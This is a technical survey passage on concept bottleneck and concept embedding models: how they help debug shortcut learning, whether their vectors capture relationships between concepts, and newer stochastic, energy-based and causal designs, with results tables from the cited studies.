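The most practical evidence for debugging with concepts comes from self-driving cars. On 2 September 2026, researchers at MIT and the company Motional published a study in *Nature* about the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which is not a CEM. CW-Net is a module in the middle of the planner, the neural network that decides where the car goes next. It predicts concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", shows them to the driver, and passes them to the last part of the planner. The team trained it on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes.

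MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a test car that stopped every time it approached a cyclist on a private track. The concepts on the display showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over. The safety driver had assumed that the car was reacting to the cyclist.

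Accounts of the fault differ slightly. MIT News reports that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. Tomov (2026), one of the study's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the vehicle as a whole did detect the cyclist and stop properly, but that the experimental planner did not base its decisions on the cyclist. Either way, the planner was at fault, and the driver became more careful around cyclists after learning of the fault.

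Another driving error came from a wrong concept. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, even after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. Tomov reports that this explanation helped the team resolve the problem. In the cyclist case, MIT News says only that engineers could use the finding to fix the model.

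In both cases, an experienced person watching the car drew the wrong conclusion, then corrected it after seeing the concepts. Larger online studies with scenes from Las Vegas gave similar results for people without special training, who predicted the car's behaviour better when they saw the explanations. According to Tomov, CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1 per cent.

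The driver's inference depends on the planner acting only on the concepts it displays, which Tomov says is how CW-Net works. With a CEM in its place, a low score for "close to cyclist" would not have ruled out the cyclist as the reason for braking, because the vector for "approaching stopped vehicle" might also have encoded the cyclist. The study is therefore good evidence for named concepts in general, but it does not show that a CEM would have exposed the same fault.

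### Birds on misleading backgrounds

TravelingBirds tests CEMs on a cue that no concept describes, the background of the image. Koh and colleagues made this dataset by giving the birds in CUB new backgrounds that depend on the species, and then changing the backgrounds for the test. The yellow-headed blackbird, for example, appears on aircraft carriers in training and in saunas at test time. An expert can't limit the background's influence by removing a concept from the list, so only the model's design can limit it.

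In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared models that differ in how much information from the photograph reaches the head. In a CEM or an IntCEM, the background can affect every number in the vectors. ProbCBM uses global vectors, and MixCEM combines global vectors with residuals from the photograph.

With the reduced set of concepts, MixCEM was more accurate than the CEM, the IntCEM and the other baselines on both old and new backgrounds. After the team corrected every concept on photographs with new backgrounds, MixCEM led the IntCEM by more than ten points. With all 112 concepts, MixCEM still did better than the IntCEM, but ProbCBM was more accurate than MixCEM on new backgrounds when no concepts were corrected.

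ProbCBM is robust but less accurate than the CEM on ordinary CUB photographs. It classified 68.2 per cent of the birds correctly, against 76.7 per cent for the CEM. With 22 concepts, the figures were 60.6 and 74.4 per cent. The CEM's flexible vectors therefore probably improve its accuracy on familiar photographs partly by carrying information that misleads it on unfamiliar ones. The background experiment by Cai and colleagues, in which the CEM lost most of its lead over a soft CBM, also supports this explanation.

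Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' explanation is that global vectors block information that doesn't depend on the concepts, so a model has to use the same representations whether or not a bird appears on its usual background. They believe such a model learns representations that also suit under-represented groups, such as birds on unusual backgrounds.

The first half of this is plausible, but the background can still influence the concept scores, which global vectors do nothing to prevent. MixCEM's residuals also still reach the head when the background itself makes the model confident of a concept. The second half is harder to apply to TravelingBirds. If every training photograph of a species has the same kind of background, as the published examples suggest, there is no under-represented group to learn from. CBDebug-style reweighting would then fail too, because it can only give more weight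 to exceptions already in the training data.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of global vectors. ProbCBM predicts the species by measuring distances to a learnt vector for each class, while the other models use a linear head, so some of its advantage may come from this difference.

### Coloured digits

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the misleading cue was itself a concept. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the concepts were the digit and its colour. All odd digits were green in the training images, but at test time all even digits were green instead. The team compared scalar CBMs, a CEM and their own causal model, C²BM, which predicts each variable only from those that a graph lists as its causes.

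All the models, including C²BM, learnt the shortcut and failed on the test images. The team then replaced one concept at a time with its true value. Correcting the colour made no difference to any model, probably because the colour scores were already right and the models made wrong predictions from them. Correcting the digit helped C²BM most, raising its accuracy to about 90 per cent.

C²BM gained more because colour was no longer an input to its prediction of parity. An algorithm that searches the data for causal links had found one between colour and parity, and a language model then deleted it as implausible. This repair is similar to removing "water" in the gull example, but it was made before training and by a language model instead of an expert. The CEM's head still received the colour vector alongside the corrected digit. Its digit vector may also have carried the colour, so deleting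 the colour vector might not have been enough.

The 90 per cent required somebody to supply the correct digit for every test image. A digit determines its own parity, so a head that used only the true digit could score 100 per cent. C²BM computes the weights for its prediction from each image, which may explain the remaining errors. Without the supplied digits, colour misled the encoder as much as it misled any other. Removing a cue from the head therefore does not stop the encoder from using it to estimate the remaining concepts.

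De Felice and colleagues also tried to remove an unfair influence from a fictional hiring decision based on CelebA faces. A manager considers only attractive applicants "qualified", and hires those who are qualified and have a pointy nose, which the role requires. Fixing the value of "qualified" should stop attractiveness from affecting who gets the job. They measured this effect as the average change in the hiring prediction when they switched "attractive" from absent to present.

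In C²BM, fixing "qualified" reduced this effect to zero, but in a scalar CBM with a linear head, the effect rose from 12.3 to 21.9 per cent. De Felice and colleagues explain that scalar CBMs and CEMs connect every concept directly to the label, so intervening on one concept can't block the influence of another. An auditor of a scalar CBM could at least delete the direct connection from "attractive". In a CEM, the vector for "qualified" comes from the same face photograph, so it may still encode attractiveness after the auditor has fixed its score and deleted everything else.

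## Whether the vectors capture relationships between concepts

In the hiring example, one concept depended on another, because the manager considered applicants qualified only if they were attractive. Real concepts are connected in many ways, and people rely on these connections. A birdwatcher who sees grey wings will expect a grey tail, even if leaves hide it. Several papers since 2024 argue that CEMs do not represent such connections. The architecture is stronger evidence for this claim than the main experiment testing it.

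### Four kinds of relationship

- Two concepts co-occur if they tend to be present together. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* gives the examples of grey wings with grey tails, and of patients with lung lesions, who tend to be on support devices.
- Two concepts are mutually exclusive if they can't both be present. A beak can't be both cone-shaped and hooked.
- One concept is a kind of another if its presence guarantees the other's. A rib fracture is a kind of fracture.
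- One concept causes another if changing the first would change the second. Heart failure can cause fluid to build up in the lungs.

Co-occurrence and exclusion work the same way in both directions, but other relationships, such as implication, do not. A rib fracture implies a fracture, but not the reverse. *ReCBM* (2026) proposes a model that stores co-occurrence, exclusion and implication in separate tables, and only the implication table can hold different values for each direction.

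A correction at test time normally describes the input, so knowing how often concepts occur together is enough to work out what the correction implies for other concepts. If a radiologist corrects "fluid in the lungs" from absent to present, heart failure becomes more likely, because the correction is evidence about the patient. Causes matter when someone changes the situation instead of describing it, for instance by draining the fluid, which would not cure the heart failure.

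### What the architecture leaves out

A CEM computes each concept's score and vector separately from a shared latent code. The scoring function takes one concept's vectors at a time. Different concepts' vectors are combined only in the head, which predicts the label, not the concepts. The concept loss has a separate term for each concept, so no term rewards the model for predicting a combination of concepts correctly.

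Correcting one concept does not change the others. If a birdwatcher raises the score for "grey wings" from 0.2 to 1, the score for "grey tail" stays at, say, 0.3, and its vector does not change either.

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticise CEMs by name because correcting "yellow breast" does not help to correct "yellow belly", although the two are highly correlated. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a yellow warbler. If a user tells the model that the bird's main colour is yellow, a yellow crown should become more likely, but in a standard CBM the user has to correct the crown separately. Both papers propose models that pass a correction on to related concepts.

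Papers describe the independence assumption in three ways. Sinha and Zhang write that CBMs treat concepts as mutually independent, while *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the concepts as independent given the label. Vandenhirtz and colleagues write that concepts are independent given the input, which is the most accurate description of a CEM. Across photographs, the scores for grey wings and grey tails can rise and fall together because both come from the same latent code. In their locality experiments, Raman and colleagues found that concept predictors cannot always clearly distinguish one concept from another, so correlations in the data can easily affect the scores. But a CEM can't express any dependence between concepts that remains once the photograph is fixed.

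Suppose a dim photograph shows a bird that is equally likely to be grey all over or brown all over. A CEM can give "grey wings" and "grey tail" a score of 0.5 each, and both scores are right. But treating them as independent implies a 25 per cent chance of grey wings with a brown tail, which is impossible. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are grey, the probability of a grey tail should rise to 1, but the score stays at 0.5. In a sharp photograph of a grey bird, both scores would be close to 1, and the relationship would add little. The missing relationships therefore matter most when the photograph is dark or blurred or the bird is partly hidden, and these are also the cases a person is most likely to have to correct.

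In the bird data, the colours of different body parts are among the clearest examples of concepts occurring together. This is evidence against Sinha and Zhang's suggestion that the independence assumption may hold for easily visible concepts such as colour.

A correction can still indirectly help the label prediction. The "on" vector for grey wings is trained mostly on grey-winged birds, many of which also have grey tails, so selecting that vector may favour species with both. But the correction doesn't change the vector for grey tail, which may still lower those species' scores.

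### Comparing averaged vectors

The main experiment uses the distances between vectors to test for relationships between concepts. It comes from *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, by Naveen Raman, who also led the locality study, and two co-authors. They reason that related concepts should have similar vectors, so "yellow head" should be closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail".

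A CEM's vectors differ between photographs, so the team first computed one average per concept,

v̄ⱼ = (1/|Aⱼ|) Σ vⱼ(x),

where the sum runs over Aⱼ, the training photographs that show concept j. An appendix indicates that they averaged the "on" vectors. This should make little difference, because a present concept usually has a high score.

To compare two sets of concept vectors, B and B′, they list each concept's t nearest neighbours in both sets and calculate

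δ(B, B′) = 1 − the average share of neighbours in common.

If the three nearest neighbours of "grey wings" are grey tail, grey back and grey belly in one set, and grey tail, white belly and yellow back in the other, the share is one third. The team used one neighbour for coloured MNIST and three for the other datasets. They then defined four criteria:

- Stability is the average overlap, 1 − δ, between models trained with different random seeds.
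- Robustness is the overlap between a model trained on the original data and one trained on slightly altered data, with 1 per cent of the concept labels flipped and noise added to the images.
- Responsiveness is δ itself after the team replaced the pixels and concept labels with random ones. A good set of vectors should change completely.
- Faithfulness is the overlap with a reference set in which each concept's vector has one entry per label. The entry is the total probability that a separate classifier gives to that label on photographs with the concept, minus the total on photographs without it.

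Besides CEMs, they tested three other sources of vectors. TCAV takes an ordinary trained network and fits a linear boundary between its activations for images with and without a concept. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Concept2Vec adapts a technique for learning word meanings, and learns its vectors based on which concepts appear together in the same example. The "label basis" requires no learning. Its vector for a concept is the column of zeros and ones that records which training examples have that concept. The team treats the label basis as the ground truth.

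The four datasets were coloured MNIST, dSprites, CUB and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with 13 concepts taken from medical notes.

### What the comparison found

In coloured MNIST, the digit 2 always has the same colour, so the nearest neighbour of "digit 2" should be "colour 2". The other three methods matched every digit with its colour. The CEM matched 87 per cent of the pairs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Two perfect runs and one run at 60 per cent would give these figures, so the CEM may have matched every pair in most runs.

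The table gives the results on three datasets. The rows for random neighbours, which are not from the paper, show the expected overlap if each concept's t neighbours were drawn at random. This is t/(k − 1) for k concepts, or 3/111 on CUB.

| Dataset | Vectors | Stability | Robustness | Responsiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | CEM | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| | TCAV | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
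| | Concept2Vec | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| | Label basis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Random neighbours | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| | TCAV | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| | Concept2Vec | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| | Label basis | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| | Random neighbours | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| CheXpert | CEM | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
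| | TCAV | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| | Concept2Vec | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| | Label basis | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| | Random neighbours | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

On CUB, two CEMs trained on the same data with different seeds share neighbouring concepts no more often than chance. The low robustness adds little to this finding, because retraining alone already scrambles the neighbours. Responsiveness is also uninformative, because random neighbours score as well on it as the best methods.

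The CEM does better on the other datasets. On CheXpert, its neighbours score well above chance on the criteria where chance scores are low, and they are about as stable and faithful as those of Concept2Vec, which learns directly from co-occurrence. On dSprites, the CEM's stability is 0.71, compared with 0.56 for TCAV and 0.83 for Concept2Vec. No method has a faithfulness above 0.50 on dSprites, but its concepts are only weakly correlated, so there are few relationships to capture.

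The team also grouped the bird concepts by the distances between their vectors and concluded that the CEM's groups have no pattern. The published example is less clear-cut, because four of its seven concepts are yellow parts of a bird. The other three are a grey belly, a white tail and striped wings.

These CEMs trained for only 25 epochs, compared with up to 300 in the 2022 experiments. Longer training might have made the neighbours more consistent, although the loss does not require this.

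### Filling in concepts from their neighbours

The second half of the study tests whether relationships between concepts can make corrections more useful. In "basis-aided intervention", a person supplies the true values of some concepts. For each remaining concept, the program finds the q most similar corrected concepts and averages their true values. The head then predicts from the supplied values and these averages.

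Suppose a birdwatcher has entered 1 for "grey wings", 1 for "grey back" and 0 for "yellow belly", and the model gives "grey tail" a score of 0.3. With q = 2 and good vectors, the nearest corrected concepts are "grey wings" and "grey back", so the program sets "grey tail" to 1. With bad vectors, the nearest might be "grey wings" and "yellow belly", and the program would set "grey tail" to 0.5.

The experiments used a gentler version that mixes the filled-in value with the model's own score, according to how similar the neighbours are. The formula in the appendix can give values above 1, so it must contain a misprint. Its explanation implies that a similarity of 0.8 should give 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 in the first case.

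The team applied this method to trained CEMs. On CUB, similarities from the label basis improved accuracy, mostly when the person had supplied between 20 and 80 per cent of the concept groups. A CEM trained for 50 epochs was more accurate with these similarities than one trained for 100 epochs without them. Similarities from the CEM's own vectors or from TCAV reduced accuracy on CUB by up to 10 per cent. The label basis also generally helped on coloured MNIST and dSprites, where the team had limited training so that the models would make mistakes. On CheXpert, corrections had little effect with or without the method.

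The improvement on CUB probably depends partly on all photographs of a species sharing the same labels, because a few true values narrow down the species and therefore its other labels. If each photograph had its own labels, the co-occurrence rates would predict the missing values less reliably. Near-random neighbours would explain the damage from the CEM's vectors, because the program would then be replacing mostly correct scores with the values of unrelated concepts.

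The method also copies values only between similar concepts, so it can't use the fact that white wings rule out black ones. This mattered little in the CUB experiment because the program corrected mutually exclusive concepts together.

### The two theorems

The study supports the method with two theorems about co-occurrence rates. A rate here is M_ij, the probability that concept j is present when concept i is. The first theorem says that with enough labelled examples, the rates estimated from the label basis are all close to the true ones. As printed, the required number of examples is

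n > 3/(ε²θ) · ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k²)),

where ε is the permitted error, δ now stands for the permitted probability of exceeding it, and θ is the smallest of the true rates. The logarithm is of a number between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is negative and any n satisfies the condition. The preceding line of the proof in the appendix shows that a minus sign is missing. Even with the sign restored, the bound becomes infinite when two concepts never occur together, because θ is then 0. This is the case in coloured MNIST, where no image shows both a 2 and a 3.

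The general claim still holds, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a condition that does not depend on θ. For 112 concepts, about 660 independent examples of each are enough to estimate all 12,432 rates to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. CUB's photographs are not independent, however, because all photographs of a species share the same labels.

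The second theorem covers the case where random errors in the estimated rates sometimes make the program pick the wrong neighbour. The printed inequality again has a sign error, because it puts a non-negative quantity below a non-positive one. The idea is still sound, because the program often confuses two neighbours only when their rates are close, and then the mistake makes little difference. If each rate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the program picks a neighbour that is worse by 0.3 about 2 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.005, and one that is worse by 0.05 36 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.018.

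Neither theorem involves a CEM's vectors. They support keeping a table of co-occurrence rates, which one can compute from the training labels and add to any concept bottleneck model.

### Co-occurrence as the ground truth

The label basis does best in most of these tests partly because of how the team set them up. Its stability is 1.00 by construction, because a random seed doesn't affect the labels. Its high faithfulness on CUB, 0.73, also partly reflects the setup. Every species has one list of concept labels, so with a perfect classifier and the same number of photographs for each species, the reference vectors for faithfulness would give exactly the same order of Euclidean distances as the label basis. The score falls short of 1 mainly because the real classifier makes mistakes. Other methods can still score higher than the label basis. On dSprites, its robustness was 0.19, compared with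 0.24 for the CEM and 0.40 for TCAV.

Distances between label vectors can also misrepresent how often concepts occur together. Suppose that, in 100 photographs, two beak shapes appear five times each and never together, while grey wings and grey tails appear 50 times each and together in 40. The two beak vectors differ in 10 entries and the two grey vectors in 20, so the mutually exclusive beak shapes are closer by Euclidean distance than the grey wings and tails. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, ranks the pairs correctly, with 0 for the beaks and 0.8 for the grey parts. But it would also be close to 0 for two rare, unrelated concepts, so it hardly distinguishes concepts that exclude each other from concepts that are unrelated. And because all such measures are symmetric, none can show that a rib fracture is a kind of fracture and not the reverse.

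### Changing the distances without changing the model

A more serious difficulty is that the distances between a CEM's vectors are partly arbitrary. Take a CEM with three numbers per concept, whose shared scoring function gives zero weight to the second and third. Suppose the averaged vectors are

grey wings (1, 2, 0), grey tail (1, 2, 0), green tail (1, 0, 2).

We can swap the second and third numbers in the "on" and "off" vectors for "grey tail" by swapping the matching rows of weights in its generators. If we also swap the head's weights for those two numbers, every score and prediction stays the same, for every photograph and after every correction. But the averaged vector for "grey tail" becomes (1, 0, 2), which is identical to the one for "green tail" instead of the one for "grey wings".

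Each concept's generators start training from their own random weights, and the loss doesn't favour one order over the other. Two training runs can therefore learn the same function but produce different neighbours. This could explain why the CEM's stability on CUB is at chance level, though nobody has tested this.

The swap is exact only for numbers that the scoring function leaves out, and a trained CEM may have few weights of exactly zero. Rescaling works for any CEM. One can multiply the first number in every concept's vectors by ten and divide the weights for it in the scoring function and the head by ten. The leaky ReLU allows this because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. All predictions stay the same, but the first number now dominates the distances. A penalty on large weights during training would limit this rescaling but would not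 affect the swap.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, demonstrated the general effect on two small networks without concepts. Cain transformed a hidden layer and adjusted the linear classifier after it to compensate. The predictions stayed identical, but some of each input's ten nearest neighbours changed. About eight in ten stayed the same on average (a Jaccard overlap of 0.72). A CEM's leaky ReLU and shared scoring function allow fewer transformations than Cain used, but each concept's vectors can be transformed separately.

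Cosine similarity has the same weakness. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that it can give arbitrary results for learnt vectors when training leaves their scale free. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes this to training that doesn't constrain the angles between vectors, and argues that fixing every vector's length to 1 removes the freedom to rescale. A CEM's loss doesn't constrain the angle between two concepts' vectors. Fixing their length wouldn't be enough, because swapping two numbers in one concept's vector preserves its length but changes its angle to other vectors.

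The low scores on CUB therefore show that the distances between a CEM's averaged vectors are a poor guide to how concepts are related, but not that the model has learnt nothing about those relationships. An appendix to the same study contains evidence that a CEM can learn them. When the team increased the share of coloured MNIST images in which colour matched digit, the CEM's concept, label and intervention accuracy all rose. The most likely reason, which the team also gives, is that the model can then use the colour to identify the digit.

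### Information about a concept and relationships between concepts

The claim that CEMs miss relationships is consistent with interconcept leakage, in which the "grey wings" vector reveals whether the tail is grey. Leakage concerns the tail in one photograph, whereas a relationship is a regularity across many photographs, such as "birds with grey wings usually have grey tails".

The XOR model has extreme leakage even though its two concepts are independent. In the version where both concepts have matching vectors, the "on" vectors are

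on₁ = (1 − x₂, x₁) and on₂ = (1 − x₁, x₂).

When concept 1 is present, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75, while 1 − x₂ averages 0.5. The averaged vector for concept 1 is therefore (0.5, 0.75), and the same calculation gives the same vector for concept 2. The distance between them is zero, which would suggest that the two concepts are as closely related as possible, even though they are unrelated. Averaging also removes the leaked information, because that information lies in how the vectors vary from one input to the next.

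A model can also use relationships between concepts without leakage. A hard CBM has no leakage in its zeros and ones, but if it had a table of how often concepts occur together, it could respond to a correction to "grey wings" by looking up how likely a grey tail is and updating that score.

Leaked information doesn't give a CEM a usable relationship between concepts. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a tail is brown and stores this prediction in the vectors for both "grey tail" and "grey wings". When a birdwatcher corrects the tail, only the "grey tail" vector switches. The "grey wings" vector still contains the mistake, so the bottleneck now holds conflicting information about the tail. A usable relationship would have brought the two vectors into agreement.

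Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) write in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* that CEMs treat concepts as independent of each other, but they also find finer concepts inside a CEM's vectors that nobody had labelled. For example, a CEM trained on kitchen images with the concept "contains vegetables" may separate onions from carrots within that concept's vectors.

The two claims are compatible, because the vectors contain the information about onions but not the rule that onions are vegetables. Hill and colleagues supply that rule by searching for recurring patterns only among the vectors of images where the model predicts vegetables, and defining whatever they find as a sub-concept of "contains vegetables". The same procedure would also treat a pattern that reflected the colour of the worktop as a sub-concept of "contains vegetables", so a person still has to look at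 example images and decide what each pattern means.

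## Models that build relationships between concepts in

A birdwatcher who corrects "grey wings" in a CEM still has to correct "grey tail" herself, even if the vectors contain information about both. Several newer designs make a correction spread to other concepts. They differ in which relationships they represent and in whether they learn those relationships from data or need a person to supply them.

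### Co-occurrence as a joint distribution

The stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues predicts all the concept logits together. For a photograph x, the network outputs a mean for each logit and a covariance for each pair, which define a multivariate normal distribution:

η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)).

The model draws a set of logits from this distribution, converts each logit into a probability and uses that probability to draw a 0 or a 1. The head receives only these zeros and ones, and the model averages the head's label predictions over many draws.

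When a person corrects a set of concepts S, the model updates the means of the remaining concepts R with the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution:

μ̄_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S).

Here η′_S stands for the corrected logits. Suppose "grey wings" and "grey tail" both have a mean logit of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Each concept starts with a probability of 0.5. If a correction sets the logit for grey wings to 2, the mean logit for grey tail moves to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, or a probability of about 0.83. The variance of the grey tail logit falls to 0.36, and averaging over it gives a probability of 0.82. In a CEM, the score for grey tail would stay at 0.5.

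A person supplies a 0 or a 1, so the model must set the corrected logit. The percentiles that Koh and colleagues used can move a logit in the wrong direction. If the model already gives grey wings a logit of 3 and the 95th percentile is 2, confirming the grey wings would lower their logit by 1 and the tail's by 0.8. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit in the right direction until it reaches the edge of a 99 per cent confidence region. For a single concept, this edge is 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. In the example, this would raise the probability of a grey tail to about 0.89.

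Because the size of this shift doesn't depend on the original score, confirming what the model already predicted can affect other concepts as much as a surprising correction does. For example, suppose "fracture" has a mean logit of 0 (probability 0.50) and "rib fracture" has a mean logit of −2 (probability 0.12), with the same variances and covariance as before. Confirming a rib fracture raises "fracture" to 0.89, while confirming a fracture raises "rib fracture" only to 0.52, which is a reasonable asymmetry. But if a radiologist confirms that no rib is broken, "fracture" falls from 0.50 to 0.11. It should fall only to (0.50 − 0.12)/0.88, or 0.43, because every rib fracture is a fracture.

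Before any corrections, the stochastic CBM classified 69.9 per cent of the CUB birds correctly and the CEM 69.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the CEM was slightly ahead, with 72.2 per cent against 71.7. When a program corrected the most uncertain concepts first, the stochastic CBM improved faster than the CEM, especially over the first few corrections. However, Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained the CEM without RandInt, so that no model in the comparison had received corrections during training. This result doesn't show that a stochastic CBM would beat a CEM trained in the usual way.

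The size of the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts. For 112 concepts it has 6,328 different entries, and for the 892 concepts the team used on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it has about 398,000. By default, the network predicts a new matrix for every photograph. A variant that needs less computation learns one matrix for the whole dataset, which people can inspect as a map of related concepts. This variant was less accurate on photographs.

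Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that a stochastic CBM took about as long to train as an ordinary CBM, while *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that it took nine times as long on CUB. The second study froze the image network before training the rest, so the concept layers probably accounted for a much larger share of its training time.

### Adding a covariance to an existing model

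Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a trained CBM. They freeze it, use its logits as the means and train only a small module that supplies the covariance. Training the module on CUB took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 for training a stochastic CBM from scratch. The saving depends on already having the CBM, which took 7,204 seconds to train.

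The extended model classified 68.4 per cent of the birds correctly before corrections, compared with 67.4 per cent for the original CBM and 65.5 per cent for the stochastic CBM. Its label accuracy averaged about 96.8 per cent over the full series of corrections, compared with 95.5 per cent for the original CBM and 96.7 per cent for the stochastic CBM, but the stochastic CBM did better after only a few corrections. Including corrections in training raised the extended model's average to 97.0 per cent, but training took 14,084 seconds.

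Switching the module off restores the original model's predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest this could matter in medicine, where a regulator may have approved the original model and might not allow retraining. They tested the method on one dataset, and their main comparison doesn't include a CEM. A similar module could adjust a CEM's scores, but not its "on" and "off" vectors.

### Spreading corrections to unlabelled variables

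A stochastic CBM loses accuracy when important concepts are missing, because its head receives only zeros and ones for the listed concepts. Marcou and colleagues' residual version, published in October 2026, adds unlabelled variables to the same normal distribution, so 22 bird concepts and 20 unlabelled variables share one covariance matrix with 42 rows. Correcting a concept then shifts the unlabelled variables that correlate with it, whereas in a hybrid CBM they would keep their old values.

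The table gives label accuracy in per cent before corrections. The team trained the CEM with RandInt, and the residual version with the extra loss on label predictions made from true concept values.

| Dataset | Concepts | CEM | Stochastic CBM | Residual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, complete | 112 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 71.8 |
| CUB, reduced | 22 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 68.2 |
| AwA2, complete | 85 | 92.6 | 91.9 | 92.8 |
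| AwA2, reduced | 9 | 91.9 | 68.4 | 91.8 |

The unlabelled variables recover the accuracy that the stochastic CBM loses on the reduced sets. On the reduced CUB set, the residual version was also more accurate than the CEM after a few corrections. With every concept corrected, its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent but was slightly lower than the CEM's.

On both versions of AwA2, however, the first few corrections slightly worsened concept scores overall, possibly because Marcou and colleagues chose the corrected logits by percentile, which can push related concepts in the wrong direction when the model is already confident. Concept scores on AwA2 are very accurate to begin with, so there is little for a correction to improve and many accurate scores that it could worsen.

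It is also unclear how much the spreading contributes to label accuracy. The main experiments vary the extra loss and the number of unlabelled variables, but don't include a model in which the concepts and the unlabelled variables have zero covariance. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the means of the concepts and the unlabelled variables can rise and fall together across photographs even when the two have almost no covariance for any one photograph. Correcting a concept would then barely change the unlabelled variables.

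### Autoregressive and energy-based models

A normal distribution captures only relationships between pairs of concepts, and a change in one logit always moves another in proportion. Two other designs can learn more complex relationships.

An autoregressive CBM, which Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts the concepts in a fixed order. Each concept has its own small network, which receives the image features and the values of all earlier concepts. If "grey wings" comes before "grey tail", correcting the wings directly changes the input for predicting the tail. To spread a correction to earlier concepts, the model draws many possible sets of concepts and gives more weight to those that make the corrected value likely. In the experiments of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, this design took 15 times as long as an ordinary CBM to process the test images. It responded better to corrections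 than a hard CBM, but usually matched or beat the stochastic CBM only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected.

The energy-based model of Xu and colleagues scores whole combinations of image, concepts and label. The score is the sum of three "energies", each of which is lower when the items it compares fit together: one for the image and the label, one for the image and each concept, and one for all the concepts and the label. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total. If a person corrects the model by marking the breast as yellow, it holds that value fixed and searches again for the other concepts and the label. If yellow breasts and yellow bellies usually occur together, the third energy is lower when the belly is yellow too.

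The third energy takes all the concepts at once, so it can represent relationships among three or more. It can also be used to calculate the model's own probability estimates, such as how likely a Kentucky warbler with a black bill is to have a black crown. Like a CEM, the model has an "on" and an "off" vector for each concept, but its vectors are the same for every photograph.

The search makes each prediction take more computation, and during training the model can sample only a small part of the possible concept combinations, since 112 concepts have 2¹¹² of them. Xu and colleagues report that their model outperforms earlier concept models on real datasets. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the design did not give satisfactory results in its own set-up.

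### Corrections that follow causes

None of these models distinguishes causes from effects. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from both "smoker" and "cough". A user might conclude that treating the cough would lower the risk of cancer.

C²BM arranges the concepts and the label in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The model uses the image directly to predict the concepts that have no causes in the graph. It then computes every other variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes, using weights that a small network derives from the image. If heart failure causes fluid in the lungs and the weight for a given X-ray is 0.8, raising "heart failure" from 0.2 to 1 raises the sum for "fluid in the lungs" from 0.16 to 0.8.

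In a causal model, a correction changes only the variables downstream of it. Correcting "fluid in the lungs" to present leaves "heart failure" unchanged, whereas a stochastic CBM would raise both scores. Most corrections at test time describe the input, so the causal rule loses useful evidence whenever a person corrects an effect before its cause.

De Felice and colleagues tested corrections in the order that suits their model, starting with causes and moving step by step down the graph. They measured accuracy on the variables further down, including the label. C²BM improved with fewer corrections than the other models, including a CEM and a stochastic CBM. A CEM is at a disadvantage on this measure because correcting one of its concepts doesn't change the others. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* corrected concepts in random order and found that corrections helped less on CelebA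 faces, where C²BM's label accuracy hardly changed until more than five of the seven concepts were right.

Before corrections, C²BM is about as accurate as a CEM. Both scored 74.7 per cent on CelebA. On chest X-rays with a collapsed lung as the label, C²BM scored 80.5 per cent and the CEM 80.1. On a small medical dataset with some concepts removed, C²BM scored 70.8 per cent, compared with 69.7 for the CEM and 56.0 for a scalar CBM with a linear head. C²BM matches the CEM because its image-dependent weights let unnamed information influence the prediction. It therefore faces the same objection as a CEM, that the displayed concepts don't fully account for the label.

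### Where the causal graph comes from

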